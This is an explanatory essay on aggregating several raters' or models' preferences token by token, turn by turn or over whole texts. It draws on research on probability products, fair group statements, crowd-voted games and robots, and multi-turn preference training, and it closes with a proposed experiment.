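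| Reply | Rater 1's model | Rater 2's model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook curry | 87.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Cook lasagne | 0.6% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Order pizza | 11.9% | 11.9% | 1.4% |

When the two models' probabilities for each complete reply are multiplied, "order pizza" has the largest product. Once the products are rescaled to sum to 100%, "order pizza" should appear 58% of the time. But both models give "cook" a probability of about 88% as the first word, so a system that multiplies and rescales one word at a time opens with "cook" 98% of the time.

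Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in real text. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities under the two prompts should favour physicists who were also authors. When the researchers multiplied the probabilities of complete endings, "Carl Sagan" scored well. When they multiplied and rescaled the probabilities at every token, endings such as "a great guy" received relatively more probability. The word "a" is plausible after both prompts because many different endings can follow it.

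Two hundred endings were scored with a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author, to check which method came closer to the intended meaning. The probabilities from this prompt had a correlation of 0.958 with those from combining complete endings, but only 0.090 with those from combining tokens.

Scoring every possible text is impossible, so Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo. The system writes several drafts at once and keeps a running weight for each to correct for the difference between the token-level and whole-text probabilities. It periodically drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. With enough drafts, the results approach the intended distribution over complete texts.

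The tests covered five tasks, including mathematics problems and database queries, and combined either two models or two prompts for the same model. Methods that favour answers to which both models give high probability usually outperformed the better model, except on multiple-choice questions. These methods were generally more accurate when they approximated the whole-text distribution more closely. Every task had answers that a computer could check, so the results don't show how well the method works for advice or conversation.

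### A fair lottery over complete texts

Blair and Larson start from people's opinions instead of models' skills. They want a statement that reflects a group fairly. Their first method chooses the lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare, which is the product of the participants' expected benefits. A participant's benefit from a statement is the probability that her own policy would have produced it. The model then carries out the lottery through the induced policy.

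Suppose three participants value only statement X and two value only statement Y, all equally strongly. Maximising the total benefit would always select X, while maximising the product of the participants' expected benefits selects X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. Blair and Larson show that a lottery that maximises this product is always in the core, which here means that no subgroup could do better with its proportional share of the probability. A lottery that always selected X would not be in the core, because the two supporters of Y make up 40% of the group and could use their share to get Y 40% of the time.

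Using a product also avoids a problem that Alamdari and colleagues found with adding rewards. If one participant's numbers all double, every lottery's product doubles too, so the choice stays the same.

In a simulation with three options at each of four steps, no subgroup could improve on the lottery that Blair and Larson's method selected, however polarised the participants were. Always writing the statement with the highest total benefit gave subgroups more reason to object as polarisation increased.

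The method needs a list of all possible statements. The simulation had only 81, but with three options at each of 50 tokens there would be about 7 × 10²³. Blair and Larson therefore group tokens into chunks. If the model proposed three ten-token chunks at each point, there would be only 243 statements.

The lottery remains fair among the remaining statements, but those may be poor. Blair and Larson prove that there is no limit to how much a group can lose this way. Suppose two participants each value one statement at 0.9 and another at 0.01. If chunking removes the first, the best possible product of their values falls from 0.81 to 0.0001. Lowering the value of the second statement can make the loss arbitrarily large. This is a worst case, in which chunking removes the statement that both participants want.

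### Searching for one statement

A group that wants a single statement can't use a lottery in which X and Y take turns, so Blair and Larson look for the statement that makes the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. They warn that choosing one token at a time may favour noncommittal words when no available word suits everyone, even though a more controversial opening might lead to a better statement once suitably qualified.

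A word that scores well on its own can lead to statements that score badly. Two kinds of search aim to avoid this. Lookahead explores short continuations before choosing each token, and beam search extends several partial statements in parallel. In the dinner example, looking two words ahead is enough. The less satisfied rater's model gives "cook" 88% and "order" 12%, but "cook curry" only 0.6% and "order pizza" 11.9%.

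Blair and Larson tested these methods on three questions from earlier research, including whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. They used a small language model to represent each participant and scored each statement by its egalitarian perplexity, which measures how improbable the statement is under the model of the participant it suits least. A perplexity of 3 means that this model gave the statement's tokens a typical probability of one-third.

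| Method | Egalitarian perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 |

The Habermas Machine, originally a Google DeepMind system, drafts complete statements, revises them in response to critiques and chooses between them based on the participants' preferences. Here, a language model filled every role.

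These figures favour token-level search, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The search methods directly optimised the quantity the experiment measured, and the same model guided the search and scored the results. The best-of-four method optimised that quantity too, but only by choosing among finished drafts. After each search, a model tidied up the statement, so the final wording did not come purely from choosing tokens.

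Blair and Larson address some of these problems in a second set of experiments, reported in an appendix. A different model, Gemma, wrote the statements. Gemma and Llama, the model from the first experiment, both scored them, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the average of the worst rank that GPT-4.1 assigned on any participant's behalf.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
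|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 complete drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Picking the best of 50 drafts came first on all three measures. Beam search was a close second when Gemma scored its own statements, but when Llama scored them, it did worse than picking the best of five drafts. Some of beam search's advantage under Gemma's scoring may therefore have come from finding wording that suited that model. The methods also needed different amounts of computation, so the table doesn't show which is best for a given amount.

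Searching more widely didn't reliably help. Perplexity, measured with Gemma, rose from 7.84 to 12.56 when beam search kept eight partial statements instead of four. Blair and Larson think the wider search probably discarded good statements too early because it scored them on their openings, which is the problem search was supposed to reduce.

Another question is how well a model's probabilities represent a person. Blair and Larson checked whether the models at least reacted to the right words. When they told a model that it was morning, the probabilities changed most where one version of a text had "spaghetti" and the other had "pancakes". They also used data from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements about it. The more of a person's opinion the model saw, the better its probabilities predicted that person's ratings, but Blair and Larson call the correlation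 "somewhat low" even with the full opinion.

A low perplexity therefore doesn't establish that the least satisfied participant would accept the statement. She might dislike a statement that sounds like her, or prefer one she would never have written. To find out, researchers would need to show participants statements from token-level search alongside the best of several complete drafts, without saying which was which. Blair and Larson suggest that, until their methods are better understood, groups should use the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

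## Combining raters at every turn or move

Several crowds have voted on every move of a game or every reply in a conversation, though no human panel could vote on every token.

### A chess game by public vote

In 1999 Microsoft hosted an Internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and anyone who wanted to vote against him. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes the procedure. Kasparov moved every other day. Four young players, hired as coaches, each recommended a reply, and the public had 18 hours to vote. The voters, known as the World Team, played whichever move got the most votes.

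*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the moves the coaches recommended. The others debated on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regulars became respected analysts. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the two groups. She kept a public tree of possible moves and countermoves. According to *Kasparov versus the World*, an account of the game, the tree helped the team focus and gave voters a common reference point. Krush's recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50.

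Move 10 was a new queen move that Krush had found while preparing. She presented it on the bulletin board and told another coach in advance that she would propose it, and the move narrowly won the vote. The next few moves were forced, meaning that any alternative would have been clearly worse, so voters who had opposed the plan had little opportunity to abandon it halfway. In a conversation, a group can usually abandon its plan more easily.

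Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Marko and Haworth's notes identify move 54 as the losing mistake. Krush had recommended that move, so the defeat can't simply be blamed on a divided crowd, although the coaches disagreed toward the end and the voters rejected several of her recommendations. Following one leader kept the team consistent, but it also meant that the team repeated her errors. The vote counts aren't entirely reliable, since one team member showed that he could supply 5% of the vote for a move by himself.

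Later crowds have had mixed results. In 2024, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated an online crowd in 24 moves (McShane, 2024). Magnus Carlsen drew with another crowd in 2025, though Improve the News' *Chess Champion Carlsen Draws Against Online Players* (2025) suggests that many voters probably used chess computers.

### A million players and one character

Aleta and Moreno (2018), in *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, studied Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 event in which more than a million people controlled one video-game character over 17 days. Players typed one of seven commands into a chat window. At first, the game carried out commands as they arrived, without a vote, and ignored any that came while the character was already moving. Players saw the game 20 to 30 seconds late, so they chose commands based on an earlier state of the game.

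This rule in effect gave each step to a random player. Many mistakes did little harm, since a step to the left can undo a step to the right. One path, however, ran beside a ledge that the character could jump down but not climb. The crowd took more than 15 hours to cross an area that takes less than two minutes by the best route. To see why, suppose 5% of commands are "down" and the path is 20 steps long. The chance of crossing without a fall is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If 10% of commands are "down", the chance is about 12%. With a majority vote at every step, such a small minority would never decide the move.

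On the sixth day, after the players had been stuck in a puzzle for almost 24 hours, the developer introduced voting. Every ten seconds, and later every five, the game carried out the most popular command. A single command could now contain up to nine button presses, so players could vote for a short plan instead of one step. Many players hated the change and protested by sending "start9", which repeatedly opened and closed a menu and stalled the game for more than eight minutes. The developer removed voting but brought it back two hours later as an option, which players could turn on or off through a separate, continuous vote.

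*Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) reports that voting made the character slower and more cautious but got it past the hardest challenges. The players had no leader and could do little to coordinate in real time. They finished the game mainly because they shared a goal and could recover from most mistakes, though not from accidentally releasing some of their strongest Pokémon.

### Voting on a robot's movements

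Lasecki, Murray and colleagues (2011), in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, compared several ways of combining people's commands. Their system, Legion, let paid online workers steer a small robot around obstacles to a tea kettle. Workers watched live video and could see whether the robot had last followed them or the crowd. They couldn't talk to each other. Legion also hid the crowd's chosen key, because workers in earlier trials had copied it. Each worker earned 5 cents if the crowd finished the task, plus up to 10 cents based partly on how closely they agreed with the others.

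| Who controlled the robot | Successful runs out of 10 | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One worker throughout | 4 | 56 |
| Everyone, with every key press sent to the robot | 8 | 206 |
| Everyone, by a weighted vote each second | 8 | 232 |
| A random worker, replaced if she stopped | 10 | 166 |
| The worker who agreed most with the crowd | 10 | 102 |

Lasecki and colleagues point out that voting can combine parts of different plans into a course that no worker intended. Suppose three workers want to pass an obstacle on the left and two on the right. In the first second, left wins three votes to two. In the next second, two of the workers who prefer left press their keys too late, so right wins two to one. The robot turns back toward the obstacle although no worker has changed their mind, so the group fails the fourth test of coherence, on abandoned plans.

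Voting did even worse when workers had to copy a table into a spreadsheet, a task they could reasonably do in many different orders. None of the ten runs with voting succeeded, compared with nine out of ten when either a random worker or a chosen leader was in control.

A randomly chosen worker completed as many runs as a leader chosen for agreeing with the crowd. The main advantage of putting one person in control therefore seems to have been that she could finish what she had started, and someone could replace her if she left. Choosing the leader by agreement did make the robot significantly faster. Voting was also limited to one command per second, so the results don't show how much of its failure came from mixing different people's plans.

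### A conversation run by a crowd

In *Chorus*, Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues (2013) used voting to run a chat assistant. A group of workers proposed replies and voted on them, while the user seemed to be talking to one person. The system sent a reply once a majority of connected workers supported it. Workers earned one cent for backing a successful reply and three cents for writing one. They could see all proposed replies and, in the full system, a list of important facts from earlier conversations. A separate group maintained the list because doing both jobs had proved too much for one group.

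In the main test, twelve users asked about things like dog breeds for a small flat or a lasagne recipe without meat or gluten. Workers wrote 960 messages, of which 88% were on topic, compared with 96% of the messages that reached the user after a vote. The crowd met the user's needs in all 24 of its conversations, while a single worker failed to do so in four out of twelve.

However, in half of the crowd's 24 conversations, the workers didn't vote and the user saw every message they wrote. The crowd's reliability therefore came from having several workers, and voting mainly removed poor messages. Staying on topic is also a weaker standard than coherence, since a recommendation for a large dog and a later warning against large dogs would both be on topic. The researchers checked replies against the facts the user had given, but they published no measure of contradictions between replies.

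Later versions put more emphasis on memory. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes the public version of Chorus, in which workers could list important facts for those who joined later. *Evorus* (2018) also showed workers records of previous conversations with the same user. *Automated Support for Collective Memory of Conversational Interactions* says that consistency is difficult when the workers change, and proposes software to retrieve relevant parts of earlier conversations. A panel of raters whose members change from one reply to the next would have the same difficulty.

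### Why these crowds were an easy case

The members of each crowd mostly had the same goal, whether that was to beat Kasparov, finish the game, reach the kettle or answer the user. They disagreed about how to achieve it, and some made mistakes or played pranks. These cases are therefore weak evidence about raters who disagree about what a good reply is. The paradoxes in earlier sections also concern people who are each consistent, but a record of votes doesn't show what each participant would have done alone, so we can't tell whether consistent people produced the incoherent behaviour.

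Paying workers to agree probably helped the crowds coordinate, but it also encourages people to guess what others will choose, so a developer would not learn what raters really think. Each vote also directly controlled the next action. A model trained on votes instead learns from all of them together, and it may average out a change of plan that happened in only a few conversations.

### Judging one reply or the whole conversation

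The simplest way to extend standard training to conversations is to treat each reply as a separate problem. A rater reads the conversation so far and chooses between two possible next replies. Alternatively, she can compare two complete conversations that began the same way.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue for comparing complete conversations. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks information, it may do better to ask for details. A rater can't easily tell which is better until she sees how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. Suppose someone asks why her laptop keeps shutting down, and an immediate guess would solve the problem 40% of the time, while asking one question first would solve it 90% of the time. A rater who sees only the next reply may well prefer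 the guess, because a question by itself solves nothing.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small language models to play a teacher. Another model played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or practical work, which the teacher wasn't told in advance. Google's Gemini Ultra acted as the rater. One version of the teacher learned from comparisons of single replies, in which the rater took into account how each reply would affect the whole conversation. Another learned from comparisons of complete lessons.

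When both versions used the standard method, with a reward model, Gemini Ultra preferred the teacher trained on complete lessons 55% of the time with 770 million parameters and 82% of the time with 3 billion. A new method based on Nash learning raised these figures to 72% and at least 93%. But the new method changed more than the feedback, so 55% and 82% better estimate the effect of judging complete lessons.

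The researchers also continued the lesson to the end from each of two possible replies and had the AI rater compare the finished lessons. With the standard method, the teacher trained directly on complete lessons still won 59% of the time, according to a smaller AI judge. One likely reason is that a reply's value depends on how the teacher continues the lesson, which changes during training. Also, the two lessons are identical up to the reply, so the rater never compares them with a lesson that started differently.

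All of these labels came from an AI rater applying one set of instructions, so disagreement among raters can't explain the results. Judging replies one at a time can make training worse even with a single rater. However, the experiment measured which lessons the AI judge preferred, not how often the teacher contradicted itself or dropped a plan.

Judging complete conversations takes a lot of work. If two lessons have ten replies each, a rater must read all twenty to make one choice, and that choice doesn't show which replies made one lesson better. Even so, a model can learn from such choices. In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. When trained with the new method on comparisons of complete conversations, it scored 58.6 on average, about the same as the 58.4 it scored when trained on the prices themselves.

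### Training on longer conversations since 2024

Researchers have since tried to account for a reply's later effects, as whole-conversation feedback does, while keeping the convenience of judging single replies. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that comparisons of long conversations are often impractical to collect. Its method records complete conversations between rounds of deployment, then uses them to score new replies without simulating what would follow. The paper proves that improving single replies in this way also improves the policy for the whole conversation.

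Other methods score every turn but train on a combined result. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) describes a model that infers a user's preferences as they talk. Each inference is scored for qualities such as completeness and consistency, and the model learns from a weighted sum of the scores over the whole conversation. The developer has to choose the weights. If early turns received most of the weight, for example, training would do little to improve the model's performance in later ones.

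*POLO* (2025) uses both kinds of feedback to design molecules through a series of changes. A score for the complete series discourages changes that look promising at first but do not lead to a good molecule, while comparisons within the series give more detailed guidance. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a voice assistant that is still trained on single turns. It learns from pairs of candidate replies to each thing the user says, taking the earlier conversation into account.

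*User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) reports turn-by-turn results for a system that recommends products to a simulated user. In the main test, its recommendations improved steadily over the conversation. With noisy feedback, the share of cases in which a suitable item was among the top ten rose from 16.1% at the first turn to 18.2% at the second, and was 18.1% at the fifth. In a harder test with a "blind" simulator, the share rose to 19.4% at the second turn but fell to 16.7% by the fifth. The paper concludes that the method avoids a build-up of errors, although most of the early gain in the harder test was lost.

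These systems for personalisation, molecules, speech and recommendation learned from simulators, AI judges or fixed criteria. They therefore address short-sighted feedback, but do not show what happens when several people want the conversation to go in different directions.

### Labels on single reasoning steps

Developers face a similar choice when they train models to reason. Outcome supervision labels only the final answer as right or wrong, while process supervision also labels each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues used step labels to train a reward model that chose among many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the competition mathematics problems in a test set, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, so this gap doesn't come purely from the labels.

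Step labels help because they show where a solution went wrong and reveal when a model reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, would score about 60%. This method assumes that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong, which suits a proof better than a conversation.

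When a step is objectively right or wrong, disagreement among raters mostly comes from mistakes, and adding raters helps. If each rater judges a step correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, one rater will judge all ten steps of a solution correctly only 35% of the time. A majority of three will do so 75% of the time, and a majority of nine 99% of the time. The majority's judgments about premises and conclusions also contradict one another less often, because correct judgments are always consistent.

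Adding raters brings a panel closer to the right answer on a mathematical step, but it doesn't help in this way when people have different values. Suppose the public is evenly divided among the three rankings in the original filing-cabinet example. A random panel of three has a 22% chance of producing a majority cycle, because a cycle requires each member to hold a different ranking. As the panel grows, the chance approaches 100%, because a larger panel reproduces the public's cycle more reliably.

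The contrast isn't absolute, because raters may all miss the same subtle error, and adding more of them won't help. They may also agree that a step is correct but disagree about whether it is useful. If one rater wants to solve a problem by algebra and another by geometry, a panel that chose each step by vote could alternate between the two methods and never finish, much as the voting crowd did with the spreadsheet. Labelling complete solutions reduces this risk, because each solution already followed its own plan before the raters saw it.

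### Short-sighted feedback and disagreement

A conversation can therefore become incoherent for two reasons. The feedback may reflect only the immediate appeal of each reply, so the model learns to give attractive replies that don't advance the conversation. Or the raters may disagree, so their combined choices don't follow any one person's plan.

| | One rater | Several raters who disagree |
|---|---|---|
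| Judge each reply | Short-sighted feedback | Both problems |
| Judge whole conversations | Neither problem | Disagreement |

The two problems need different remedies. In the laptop example, raters who see only the next reply might all prefer the immediate guess to the question. Any voting rule that respects unanimity would then choose the guess, so a better voting rule wouldn't help. The raters need to see, or accurately predict, how the conversation will continue.

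Showing raters complete conversations won't settle a real disagreement. Three raters could read three finished lessons in full, and their combined rankings could still form a cycle. The developer would then need a way to choose among the lessons, such as the voting methods described earlier. Differences in patience also count as disagreement, since they can make a group abandon its plans even when every member looks ahead.

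The two problems can produce similar transcripts. Suppose a tutor starts a lesson with questions, then switches to lecturing after two replies. Each reply may have looked good to a rater who wasn't thinking about the rest of the lesson, or raters who like discussion may have chosen the first two replies and raters who like lectures the third. A developer could investigate by asking each rater to guide a complete lesson alone. If the lessons still change direction without a reason, disagreement between raters can't be the whole explanation.

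Keeping the same rater throughout a conversation should remove changes of plan caused by switching raters, as it did for Legion. Different raters could still guide different conversations, and the model would learn from all of them. Each conversation would show the model one person's plan carried through to the end.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

To measure both effects, researchers would need to vary the number of raters and the size of the step in the same experiment. A lesson with four replies from an AI tutor would be a reasonable test. The researchers would recruit raters known to disagree about teaching and have each guide some lessons alone and others as part of a panel of five. A simulated student would give every group the same starting point.

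In half of the lessons, the raters would choose among four drafts of each reply, and the lesson would continue from the winner. In the other half, they would choose among four complete lessons. In both halves, each rater would read 16 tutor replies, and the panels would use the same voting rule. Judges who didn't know how the raters had made their choices would then look for contradictions and abandoned plans.

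Suppose the judges found abandoned plans in the following shares of lessons. These figures are invented.

| | One rater | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chose each reply | 10% | 25% |
| Chose a complete lesson | 4% | 6% |

With a single rater, choosing reply by reply raises the rate of abandoned plans by 6 percentage points. Using a panel to judge complete lessons raises it by 2. Together these effects would raise the rate from 4% to 12%, but the panel that chose each reply abandoned its plan in 25% of lessons. The remaining 13 points would be the specific effect of stepwise aggregation, which comes from combining the two. If that remainder were close to zero, there would be little reason to worry about combining raters at every reply, beyond the separate problems of short-sightedness and disagreement.

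The researchers should also apply the fifth test of coherence by counting how often every rater on a panel prefers another available lesson to the one the panel produced.

Researchers could add two more panels to test what seems to have helped the crowds. One would write a plan at the start and see it before every vote, like the World Team with Krush's analysis tree. The other would elect a member to choose all the replies in a lesson. If a written plan prevented most changes of direction, developers could keep collecting judgments of single replies, which are cheaper, and show raters the plan.

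Finally, the researchers should train a separate model on each group's choices and have it teach new lessons without the raters. Training might average out a panel's inconsistencies, or the model might learn to change direction halfway through a lesson.
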